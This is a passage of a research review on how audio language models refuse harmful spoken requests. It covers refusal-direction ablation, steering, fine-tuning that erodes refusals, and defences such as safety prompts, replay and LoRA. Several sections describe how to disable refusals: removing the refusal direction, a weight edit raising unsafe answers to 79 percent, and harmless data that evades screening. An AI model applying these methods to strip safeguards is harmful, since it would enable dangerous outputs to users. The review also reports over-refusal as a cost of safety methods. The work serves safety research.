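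Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that the refusal direction also explains the side effects of other vectors. They steered six text models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, which changed the unsafe answer rate by up to 57 points one way and 50 the other. In five of the six models, the size and sign of the change closely followed the angle between the vector and the refusal direction (correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 under a simple jailbreak prompt). Vectors that pointed away from refusal made these models less safe, whatever trait they represented. The smallest model did not show this pattern.

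### Removing the direction from speech models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, published in September 2026, Leonardo Foo and Hung-yi Lee applied the method to speech. They built 588 pairs of spoken requests across 14 categories of harm, matching each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. AdvBench supplied 498 of the harmful requests and two similar collections supplied the rest, and a synthetic voice read them word for word. The researchers generated the harmless requests from templates. One, for example, was about how incident responders contain malware.

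They computed the direction from the activation at the last position before the reply. They then removed it from one layer at a time to find which layers refusal depends on. For the main test, they left out four categories (drugs, cybercrime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud) when computing the direction, then tested it on the 238 pairs from those categories.

Their measure is the refusal margin, which compares two ways for the written reply to begin:

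$$G = \ln\frac{P(\text{first token opens a refusal})}{P(\text{first token opens a compliant answer})}.$$

The first group contains tokens such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the second contains tokens such as "Sure" and "Here". If the first group has a total probability of 0.9 and the second 0.05, the margin is $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$. The table shows how the margin changed on harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers.

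| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Audio interface (adapter output) | −0.013 |
| Audio interface, 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Backbone layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Backbone layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Backbone layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Backbone layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Backbone layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so refusal openings went from roughly 940 times as likely as compliant ones to slightly less likely. Removing a random direction changed the margin by at most 0.02. Most of the effect depended on a single number per request, which measures how far the request lay along the direction. When Foo and Lee removed the direction and then added back each request's original amount, they recovered 95 percent of the lost margin.

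The result at the audio interface is less informative than it looks. A request is usually harmful because of how its words combine, and the backbone combines them, so one wouldn't expect a single refusal direction in the input vectors of a typed request either. The researchers also averaged over the whole recording there, so they could have missed a signal that depends on position. Audio does affect the outcome, since silencing the encoder's output entirely lowered the margin by 4.7 on a sample of 16 recordings.

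This kind of intervention is necessary because classifier accuracy doesn't measure a direction's effect on refusal. At layer 8, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction did almost nothing. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may restore what is removed at a single earlier layer, but this test can't confirm that because layer 15 has a large effect on its own.

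### Transfer between text and speech

The most direct test of a shared mechanism is to compute the direction from typed requests and remove it while the model processes speech. Foo and Lee typed the same requests into Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone, bypassing the speech components. The text direction had 0.99 of the speech direction's effect on spoken requests, but the speech direction had only 0.73 of the text direction's effect on typed requests.

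The speech and text directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.76. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions.) Most likely, spoken refusals depend almost entirely on things that typed refusals also use, while typed refusals depend on something that the speech direction partly misses. This is encouraging for freezing and distillation, which need the backbone to have a usable refusal mechanism for speech input.

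Arditi and colleagues showed that a small edit to a text model's weights has the same effect as removing the refusal direction. The edit raised Qwen 7B's rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 7.0 to 79.2 percent. If speech and text requests trigger the same refusal mechanism, someone with an open speech model could probably find the direction using only typed requests and disable its spoken refusals with the same kind of edit.

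To check whether the effect transferred because of shared wording rather than shared meaning, the researchers computed the direction on 541 pairs and tested it on 47 spoken requests that another model had reworded. The effect was still 75% of its original size.

### What the size of the effect includes

The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless requests paired with them came from templates, so the direction captures the form of a request as well as its harm. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with natural harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. That is still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8, so the conclusion about which layers matter still holds, but −7.10 should not count as a measure of how strongly the model reacts to harm.

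Another check supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed directions computed between pairs of harmless sets, which contain no contrast in harm. The margin changed by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight cases, slightly more than with the natural harmless prompts. This leaves some doubt about how specific the remaining effect is. The form of the requests may also inflate the 0.99, because the typed and spoken versions came from the same pairs, and rewording may not have removed the difference in form.

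The margin covers only the first token of a written reply. On 180 of Qwen2.5-Omni's replies, the margin's sign agreed 81 percent of the time with the judgment of a model that read the full reply. Agreement was 97 percent when the margin was far from zero and 70 percent for replies to harmful requests after the researchers had removed the direction. They did not test spoken output, so these results don't show what the speech decoder would have said.

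### Five models, and one that could not take part

Foo and Lee repeated the experiment on four other models. Audio Flamingo 3 has the same type of backbone as Qwen2.5-Omni, Voxtral-Mini has a Mistral backbone, and Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio are built on Llama 3.1. The last column gives the share of refusals that became harmful answers after the researchers removed the direction.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers (%) |
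|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |

In every model, removing the direction in the middle or later layers of the backbone had a far larger effect than removing it at the audio interface. The evidence is weaker for Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral-Mini, which refused too few harmful requests to pass the researchers' 70 percent threshold. For Audio Flamingo 3, the researchers also computed and tested the direction on the same 41 refused requests, so the size of the effect can't be compared with those in the other models.

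Similar changes in margin had very different consequences. Ultravox started with such a high margin that subtracting the change would still leave it leaning towards refusal by about 5.4. DeSTA2.5-Audio would be left with about 2.2, and Qwen2.5-Omni with slightly less than zero. This is only a rough explanation because the figures come from separate runs. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript with the audio, so it is the least surprising case of a speech model that refuses the way a text model does.

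The position of its peak, at layer 20 of 32, is more interesting because it comes just before about layer 22, where Lu and colleagues found that sound starts to take on the meaning of words. A warning sign in the voice may therefore arrive too late to affect refusal. The experiment can't confirm this, because it shows where the margin depends on the direction, not which layer determines whether the model refuses.

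The researchers also tried LLaMA-Omni but excluded it because it refused almost nothing. This fits its VoiceBench result, where it refused nearly all typed requests but few spoken ones. Its exclusion is the most important gap in the study. The method removes refusals, so it works only on models whose refusals have already carried over to speech to some extent. LLaMA-Omni apparently still has a refusal mechanism for typed requests that spoken requests don't trigger. Adding its text refusal direction to its activations for speech would show whether the mechanism can still produce a refusal there.

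### An internal transcript

If the backbone turns speech into something close to a transcript, a text refusal direction would also work on speech. Billa (2026) found evidence of this conversion in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, which compared speech models with cascades where Whisper transcribes the speech for the same text backbone. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox and its cascade had an agreement score of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time.

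Billa then looked inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. He converted the activations of the backbone's layers into words and found the transcript. When he erased the information that predicts the text, the models could no longer do the tasks. He did not test refusals, but his results help explain the transfer that Foo and Lee found. Foo and Lee's recordings were word-for-word readings by a synthetic voice, the easiest kind of speech for a model to transcribe internally.

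A backbone that refuses on the basis of its internal transcript would have little to go on when the harm lies in the voice. On recognising emotion in recorded dialogue, Billa's best cascade got 51.8 percent right from the words alone, while the three open speech models got between 30.2 and 43.6 percent. Such a backbone would therefore give the child who asks about the light bulb the same answer it gives an adult. Developers probably do need to train models on speech to handle such requests.

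Qwen2-Audio follows its cascade less closely, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that a transcript should be enough to solve. It is also one of the two main models in the study that appears to contradict Foo and Lee.

### Does steering fail on speech?

Lin and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from spoken questions made models less safe, and they attribute this to a difference between speech and text activations. If this explanation were true in general, speech and text requests would hardly share a refusal direction.

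Their measurements do show a difference between text and speech. They used centered kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities within two sets of activations and gives 1 when the patterns match. The score between harmful questions and their harmless counterparts was 0.67 when the questions were typed and 0.06 when they were spoken. But both scores compare harmful and harmless questions within the same kind of input, so they don't test whether the direction that produces refusals in text also does so in speech.

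The steering results are more relevant. The table shows the share of harmful spoken questions, each paired with a typed instruction, that five models answered unsafely in writing when steered with the two vectors computed from speech.

| Model | No steering (%) | Harmful to harmless (%) | Answered to refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 |
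| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |

The first vector is the refusal direction with its sign reversed, so adding it should make a model answer. It had this effect in all five models, including a rise from 7.2 to 62.8 percent in Qwen3-Omni. This supports the view that speech activations contain a working refusal direction. Lin and colleagues describe these vectors as noise, but noise would be unlikely to move five models so far in the same direction.

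When Foo and Lee added the speech direction with the usual sign to harmless spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal margin rose by 7.24. They measured only the first token, but if speech were unsuitable for steering, adding the direction should have failed.

The second vector's failure is harder to explain. The vector was meant to point towards refusal, yet it made four of the five models less safe. A likely cause is the way the researchers built it. They sorted 100 harmful questions by whether the model had refused them, and a model that refuses nearly all of them leaves only a few in the other group. The difference between the groups may then mostly reflect their topics. Li, Fastowski and colleagues' result suggests measuring the angle between this vector and the refusal direction. If the two point in opposite directions, the vector was faulty and the failure has little to do with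 speech.

SARSteer is evidence that speech and text requests share a refusal mechanism, since its steering vector comes from a typed refusal sentence and reduced unsafe answers to spoken questions in all six models tested. However, the sentence accompanied a recording, so the vector doesn't come from text alone.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Foo and Lee removed a direction and measured the first token, mostly on blunt requests. Lin and colleagues added vectors, one of them reversed, while typed text urged the model to comply. Only two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral-Mini, were tested in both studies. Qwen2-Audio is still an open case, because it failed worst with the second vector and Billa found that it behaves differently from its cascade. Repeating Foo and Lee's experiment on Qwen2-Audio would be the most useful next test.

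### The same direction with a weaker signal

Speech may activate the shared refusal direction less strongly than text does. Qwen2.5-Omni refused every spoken request in Foo and Lee's test of its replies but responded unsafely to 42 percent of those in Lin and colleagues' test. Lin and colleagues used different requests and a strict judge model, which explains part of the gap. Weaker activation may explain some of the rest.

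*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that the refusal signal weakens in models that accept text, images, audio and video. Its dataset, AdvBench-Omni, separates a request's meaning from its input type. The refusal vector becomes shorter in the middle layers, while one refusal direction stays the same across all input types.

Suppose that a model refuses once a request reaches 5 along the refusal direction. A typed harmful request might reach 8, while the same request split between speech and a picture reaches only 4. The model would answer the second request although its refusal mechanism is intact. The researchers' remedy, OmniSteer, combines refusal vectors into one and adds small networks that set the combined vector's strength for each input. This raised the share of harmful inputs that the models refused from 69.9 to 91.2 percent and preserved their general abilities.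 These are overall figures, so they don't measure the improvement for spoken requests alone.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) attributes weaker refusal on non-text inputs to a shift in the model's activations, which brings harmful and harmless requests closer together along the text refusal direction. The larger the shift, the more unsafe answers the models gave. Counteracting it restored the models' ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests without retraining.

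The shift can also cause over-refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that text refusal directions work on images and video as well, but that steering with them can make a model refuse safe inputs that the shift has moved towards refusal. The researchers corrected this by re-centring the activations before steering. They did not test speech.

Mixed inputs seem to be the hardest to defend against. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tested ten models that accept several types of input and found that their defences were weakest on complex inputs, especially audio combined with video. Only three models scored above 0.6 for both safety and consistency across input types, and some scored as low as 0.14 on a particular type.

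A frozen backbone and good spoken refusals may therefore not be enough to keep a voice assistant safe if it also has a camera. If the refusal direction survives but is only weakly activated, shifting activations, as Reshaping Representation Space does, should need less data than teaching refusal from scratch. This would not help where the backbone never represents the harm, as when the internal transcript omits that the speaker is a child.

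## Whether training on speech weakens refusals

A refusal mechanism that speech and text share is only useful if it still works after speech training. Freezing the backbone guarantees this for typed requests. But LLaMA-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, X-OPD and the preference-optimisation methods all update the backbone, and most safety scores for such models were measured only on the finished system. For example, LLaMA-Omni refused 11 percent of spoken AdvBench requests, but nobody reported how many it refused earlier in training. To measure the effect of speech training, researchers need to test a model that already refuses spoken requests, train it further, and repeat the same test.

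### Harmless questions, weaker refusals

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three open models, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, on harmless recordings. They froze each model's speech encoder and trained the backbone with LoRA. Their main training set contains 6,083 factual questions, such as which language people speak in Monaco, in the voices of native English speakers with 11 regional accents. To test the models, they played them the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice, and another 939 harmful requests from SafetyBench.

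Training on a random half of the data raised Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe answer rate on AdvBench from 0.19 to 12.31 percent (from 1 request to 64). With a random three quarters of the data, Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.62 to 32.69 percent (from 24 requests to 170). Training on random data did not always make a model less safe, and in one condition it made the model safer.

Some selections of harmless recordings weakened refusals far more than random selections did. A developer who screens training data for harmful content would not catch them, because they contain none.

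The most damaged version of each model kept most or all of its accuracy on a set of spoken reasoning problems. Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 58.4 percent and Audio Flamingo 3's from 52.5 to 48.5, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose slightly.

The type of training data matters too. Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe-answer rate on AdvBench stayed below 2 percent after training on two other sets of harmless spoken questions, while Kimi-Audio became much less safe on both. Data with step-by-step reasoning did little harm: after training on it, Audio Flamingo 3 gave about as many unsafe answers to AdvBench as before, and its unsafe-answer rate on SafetyBench fell from 11.7 to about 7 percent. Roh and colleagues saw models begin to comply with a harmful request and then correct themselves while reasoning. A voice assistant would have to finish that reasoning before speaking, which would delay its reply.

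Small differences between these conditions may be due to chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small text models on harmless instructions five times each, changing only the random seed. Safety fell every time, but one model complied with 73 to 82 percent of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Variation of this size can't explain Kimi-Audio's 28-point rise, but it could easily explain a gap of a few points between two ways of choosing the data.

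### The same questions as text and as audio

Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakens refusals in text models, so audio might not be the cause of the weaker refusals in speech models. To check, Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training code requires audio. The table shows unsafe answer rates on spoken AdvBench requests after training on a quarter of the data. This quarter was one of the subsets the researchers selected, not a random sample, so the increases overstate the effect of typical data.

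| Model | Before training (%) | Trained on transcripts (%) | Trained on recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 2.12 | 20.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 16.35 | 9.42 |

Training Audio Flamingo 3 on questions and answers in text made it safer, but training it on the same questions and answers in audio made it less safe. Both versions made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and the text version reduced its safety more.

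Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the adapters' design. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's output through a small two-layer network, which they think compresses speech into a region of the backbone's input space far from the text on which it learned to refuse. Training on recordings changes the backbone's behavior in that region, where its refusals were fragile, while training on transcripts has little effect there. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the backbone without this compression, so speech and text overlap, and training on either weakens the same refusals. Text does more damage because it enters exactly where the model learned to refuse.

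This explanation fits some earlier evidence. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* found that a refusal direction from typed requests worked almost perfectly on speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, as expected if the two overlap. LLaMA-Omni, which refused typed requests but few spoken ones, resembles Audio Flamingo 3.

But the explanation is based on two models. Both have a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone, which makes the comparison fairer, but the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni with a learning rate five times as high as the other model's and a smaller LoRA matrix. A better test would give one model two different adapters and train each version on both recordings and transcripts.

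Something similar happens between languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that when researchers fine-tuned text models on harmless data in nine languages, the loss of safety depended on both the training and test languages. In some settings, the models complied with unsafe requests four times as often. Developers should therefore repeat spoken safety tests after any fine-tuning, even on text alone.

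### Recognising harm without refusing it

Roh and colleagues conclude that the retrained models still recognise harmful requests but have stopped refusing them. They measured how far the activations for each AdvBench request lay along the model's original refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average near the end of the backbone was about 186 before training. It fell to 34 in a version that answered 20 percent of requests unsafely and to 8 in one that answered 32 percent unsafely. Training on transcripts left the average almost unchanged.

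The measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are less reliable because the researchers computed its refusal direction by comparing requests the original model refused with those it answered, and it answered only one. The average refusal signal fell from 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts, but the version trained on transcripts gave more unsafe answers. The loss of the refusal signal therefore doesn't fully predict the loss of refusals.

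The evidence that the models still recognise harm is also indirect. The researchers point out that the speech encoder was frozen, but this only guarantees that the backbone receives the same sounds, and the backbone still has to work out whether a request is harmful. Training a simple classifier on the backbone's activations before and after fine-tuning would test the claim directly.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three code-writing text models on harmful examples and trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests. The models no longer refused reliably, but the classifiers still scored above 0.97 in the late layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

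Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much the same after fine-tuning on harmless data. They translated each layer's activations into words. In the fine-tuned model, the probability of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the probability of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. These two studies suggest that text models, like speech models, can lose refusals while still recognising harm. Roh and colleagues suggest instead that the two kinds of model differ, because fine-tuning a text model overwrites both its recognition of harm and its refusals.

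Guo and colleagues also tried to explain why refusals are so fragile. They used the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how much a model's predictions change when its weights move slightly. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta .$$

After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue of $F$ rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. An 11-fold rise means that a step of the same size can change the predictions 11 times as much in the worst case.

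The increase may be a result of losing refusals as well as a cause. Guo and colleagues estimated $F$ from the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. These gradients are close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and they grow as refusing becomes less likely.

### A safety prompt and safer training data

Roh and colleagues found two remedies. The simpler one adds a system prompt, a typed instruction that comes before the conversation, without changing the retrained model. The prompt told the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests and explain why. The table gives the unsafe answer rates of the original models and of their most damaged versions with this prompt.

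| Model | AdvBench, original (%) | AdvBench, retrained with prompt (%) | SafetyBench, original (%) | SafetyBench, retrained with prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 0.00 | 14.16 | 0.43 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 0.00 | 11.71 | 5.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 0.58 | 3.41 | 5.92 |

On AdvBench, the prompt brought all three models to nearly zero. On SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-Omni with the prompt was still somewhat less safe than before training.

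The researchers did not report how often the prompt made the models refuse harmless requests, and the rate could be high. In AOR-Bench, Yang and colleagues tested speech models with system prompts that stressed helpfulness, scrutiny or safety. The safety prompt always produced the most refusals of requests that were harmless given the background sound, up to 100 percent in some cases. Because such a prompt can make a model refuse almost everything, its success is only partial evidence that the retrained models still recognise harm.

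The other remedy is to choose harmless training data that differs as much as possible from harmful requests. This worked best for Audio Flamingo 3, whose unsafe answer rate on AdvBench fell from 7.69 percent to between 1.35 and 5.96 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity and how much data they used. Kimi-Audio usually became safer too, but in one condition its rate rose to 21.54 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe on AdvBench every time, with rates between 1.73 and 10.77 percent. The researchers think any further training easily disturbs a model whose rate starts near zero, and they recommend the system prompt for such models.

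Background noise in the training recordings also helped preserve refusals. After training on one of the most damaging selections, Kimi-Audio's unsafe answer rate was only 0.96 percent when the researchers had mixed café noise into the recordings, and 18.46 percent when they had mixed in traffic noise. They describe the experiment as exploratory and ran it only on Kimi-Audio. If the result holds up, adding noise would be an easy precaution, since many developers already do it to make speech recognition more robust.

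### LoRA and partial freezing

Freezing only the speech encoder, as Roh and colleagues did, doesn't protect refusals. Developers who don't want to freeze the whole backbone can limit how far its weights move, for example with LoRA. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmless written instructions, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to typed requests.

| Model and training | Before (%) | After 100 examples (%) | After 5,000 examples (%) |
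|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA prevented the early collapse of refusals in both models, but with more data it only slowed the loss, especially in Llama. Full fine-tuning also cut Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after 100 examples, so these settings were harsh. However, speech developers typically train on far more than 5,000 examples. Roh and colleagues used LoRA on several thousand recordings and still saw large losses.

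A more targeted approach protects only the parts of the model that produce refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training text models with ordinary LoRA on school mathematics weakened their refusals substantially. Keeping the activations that govern refusal in place during training preserved most of their safety, and the models still did well on the mathematics.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that many protections of this kind work only at the start. A developer can block weight updates in the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training loss gradually bends later updates back towards them. Under the study's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long does 16 times the damage. This is a theoretical result about text models, but such an effect would matter most in long speech training.

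A speech developer might freeze the backbone's middle and late layers, where refusals seem to form, and train only the early ones. The frozen layers would keep their refusal mechanism, but the retrained early layers would pass them different activations, much as an adapter passes unfamiliar vectors to a fully frozen backbone. None of these studies tested this approach on a speech model.

### Mixing safety examples into speech training

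If harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harm, a few examples should be enough to restore its refusals. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the unsafe answer rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Alexos and colleagues needed 6,600 spoken questions to teach refusal to models that had little of it. Restoring refusals that a model has recently lost therefore seems to take far fewer examples than teaching them. The models mostly kept their general abilities after their refusals were restored, but the researchers measured these abilities with knowledge and reading tests, which would not detect over-refusal.

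Developers can also mix in the safety examples during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to stop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. Mixing in safety data worked best overall, particularly when the examples were ones on which an aligned and a misaligned model's predictions differed most. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning as ordinary catastrophic forgetting and adapts methods that help models keep old skills while learning new ones.

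Who writes the answers in the harmless data also matters. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model write its own answers to the harmless instructions and then trained it on those. It ended up far less harmful than versions trained on human-written answers, and after one pass through one of the datasets it was safer than before training. This supports the reasoning of Lu and colleagues, who trained DeSTA2.5-Audio on its backbone's own replies because they argued that training on another writer's style gradually overwrites what the model knows.

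These results suggest training a speech model on harmless spoken questions paired with its backbone's own answers, plus a small share of harmful spoken questions paired with the backbone's own refusals. The mix would also need typed examples, because Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni reacted so differently to text and audio. A penalty on weight changes, as in Reshaping Representation Space, might help limit over-refusal. Roh and colleagues did not try adding safety examples.

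### Training a model to speak

Roh and colleagues trained the models to answer spoken questions, but not to speak. *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, by Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), provides the closest evidence on training a model to speak, although they did not test refusals. They added 10,000 speech tokens to the vocabulary of a Llama 3.2 model and trained it in three stages: transcribing speech, reading text aloud, and answering spoken questions in speech. Most of the forgetting happened while the model learned to read aloud.

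The table shows how well the model answered typed questions and followed typed instructions. Replay means mixing in examples from earlier stages and from written conversations, one from each source for every 200 new examples.

| Typed test | Original model (%) | After speech training (%) | After speech training with replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 |
| Web questions | 61.5 | 3.6 | 55.2 |
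| Trivia | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 |
| Following instructions | 67.1 | 9.2 | 47.5 |

Replay worked far better than averaging the weights of different training stages or weakening the LoRA matrices after training. It also raised the share of correct spoken answers to the general questions from 8.0 to 28.7 percent. A model that forgets this much has very likely also lost many of its refusals. But this was a small project on four graphics cards, and few released assistants have forgotten so much. Qwen3-Omni's developers mixed text into its unfrozen training stage, which is replay on a huge scale, and the model still refuses nearly all direct harmful requests.

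The risk of weaker refusals is probably greatest in interleaved models, where the same weights generate both text and speech. When VITA-Audio, an interleaved model, was trained on spoken replies, preference training on its text tokens weakened its refusals, while supervised training strengthened them. Both effects were measured in its written replies.

Fully trained full-duplex models can refuse well. *MTR-DuplexBench* found that Moshi's success rate at following instructions fell from 68 percent in the first round of a conversation to 42 percent over ten rounds, while its refusal rate held steady. However, Moshi refused far fewer requests from the same collection in VoiceBench, and neither benchmark tested its text backbone for comparison. To find out how speech training affects refusals, researchers would have to give a model the same harmful requests before and after each stage of that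 training and score transcripts of its spoken replies.

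## What each method costs in helpfulness

Developers need to run the same before-and-after test on harmless requests, because a safety method can make an assistant less useful in ways that don't show up in its refusals of harmful requests.

### Three separate costs

Suppose a user asks aloud how to get back into their own email account. The assistant may refuse (over-refusal), give the wrong steps because it has lost general ability, or write the correct steps but garble them in speech.

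A general chat test can miss much of the helpfulness a model loses when a safety method is added. Lin and colleagues added a written safety warning called FSD to Qwen2-Audio's prompt and measured refusals on two sets of harmless requests. On AIR-Bench, a general test of audio chat, refusals rose from 1.2 to 2.6 percent and the chat score fell from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10. On harmless questions worded much like harmful ones, refusals rose from 21.6 to 63.6 percent.

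Few developers have measured over-refusal. OpenAI measured it for GPT-4o and found nearly the same rate in speech as in text. Yang, Qu and colleagues measured it for Reshaping Representation Space, as did Lin and colleagues for SARSteer. Wu and colleagues gave no separate over-refusal rate for Moshi, and Lu, Peng and colleagues gave none for SEA.

Most groups checked whether their method reduced the model's general ability. The groups that checked speech quality were mainly those that trained a model to speak. The Freeze-Omni paper counted errors in transcripts of the model's replies, Wu and colleagues tracked Moshi's pace and how well its speech matched its text, and WavAlign rated expressiveness. SEA, Reshaping Representation Space and SARSteer all scored written replies.

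### The methods side by side

The table gives one result for each method. In the two middle columns, a minus sign means fewer unsafe answers or fewer refusals of harmless requests. For DiVA, Moshi and VITA-Audio, the unsafe column counts all replies to harmful requests except refusals. A dash marks a missing figure, which may still have been measured.

| Method and model | Comparison | Unsafe answers (points) | Over-refusal (points) | General ability or chat | Developers tested spoken replies for safety |
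|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over, GPT-4o | speech against text | +2 | −1 | – | yes |
| Frozen backbone, Freeze-Omni | speech against text backbone | – | – | −10.0 points on trivia | no |
| Distillation, DiVA | speech against text | +0.9 | – | −1.0 out of 5 on open questions | no |
| Distillation, X-OPD on Qwen3-Omni | after against before | – | – | shortfall against text model cut by 7.9 points | no |
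| Spoken safety examples, FLAN-T5-XL | after against before | −37.9 | – | – | no |
| SEA with DPO, Qwen2-Audio | after against before | −15.3 | – | +0.10 out of 10 on speech chat | no |
| Reshaping Representation Space, Qwen2.5-Omni | after against before | −7.9 | +0.5 | −0.06 out of 10 on speech chat | no |
| SARSteer, Qwen2.5-Omni | with against without | −10.8 | +0.8 | – | no |
| DPO on spoken pairs, Moshi | after against before | −5.3 | – | +3.1 points on facts | yes |
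| WavAlign, VITA-Audio | after against before | −3.0 | – | +2.6 points on knowledge | no |

Only three of the ten rows have an over-refusal figure, and only two come from developers who checked the safety of the model's spoken output. The three figures are all small, but two are for methods whose designers tried to limit over-refusal, so they are weak evidence about the other seven rows.

The changes in chat scores are also small enough to be due to chance. SARSteer raised Qwen2-Audio's AIR-Bench score by 0.10, but the gain disappeared when Lin and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds. The average was 7.38 both with and without steering.

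### Why the rows don't form a ranking

The rows for GPT-4o, Freeze-Omni and DiVA show what a design loses when a request arrives as speech, while the other rows show the effect of adding a method. The models that received a method also had different starting points. VITA-Audio failed to refuse only 5.9 percent of harmful requests before training, so WavAlign could raise its refusal rate by at most 5.9 points, while Moshi had 20 points to gain.

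Even the same unmodified model gets very different scores in different studies. Lin and colleagues measured an unsafe answer rate for Qwen2.5-Omni about four times as high as Yang, Qu and colleagues did. Unmodified Qwen2-Audio's score for speech on AIR-Bench was 5.47 in the SEA study, 6.86 in the Reshaping Representation Space study and 7.67 in the SARSteer study. The gap between the lowest and highest of these scores is about 20 times the largest chat-score change in the table.

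Over-refusal figures depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. Lin and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, including "avoid", "Hello!" and "It's important to note". A helpful answer about getting an official bank statement would count as a refusal if it told the user to avoid unofficial websites. This may partly explain why Qwen2-Audio was recorded as refusing 21.6 percent of harmless questions in their test but 1.3 percent in the test that Yang, Qu and colleagues used.

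A method's results can also vary widely with its settings. SARSteer takes its steering vector from a short refusal sentence. When Lin and colleagues used a longer safety instruction instead, Kimi-Audio's unsafe answer rate fell from 10.0 to 1.2 percent, but its balanced refusal rate, which also counts harmless questions, fell from 88.8 to 69.2. Each row of the table shows one setting.

Comparisons within a single test are much more reliable. Lin and colleagues compared SARSteer with FSD and AdaShield, another written warning, on Qwen2.5-Omni, using the same questions and the same judge. SARSteer cut unsafe answers by 10.8 points, FSD by 13.8 and AdaShield by 16.8. Over-refusal rose from zero to 0.8 percent with SARSteer, 10.8 percent with FSD and 54.4 percent with AdaShield.

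### What the net score hides

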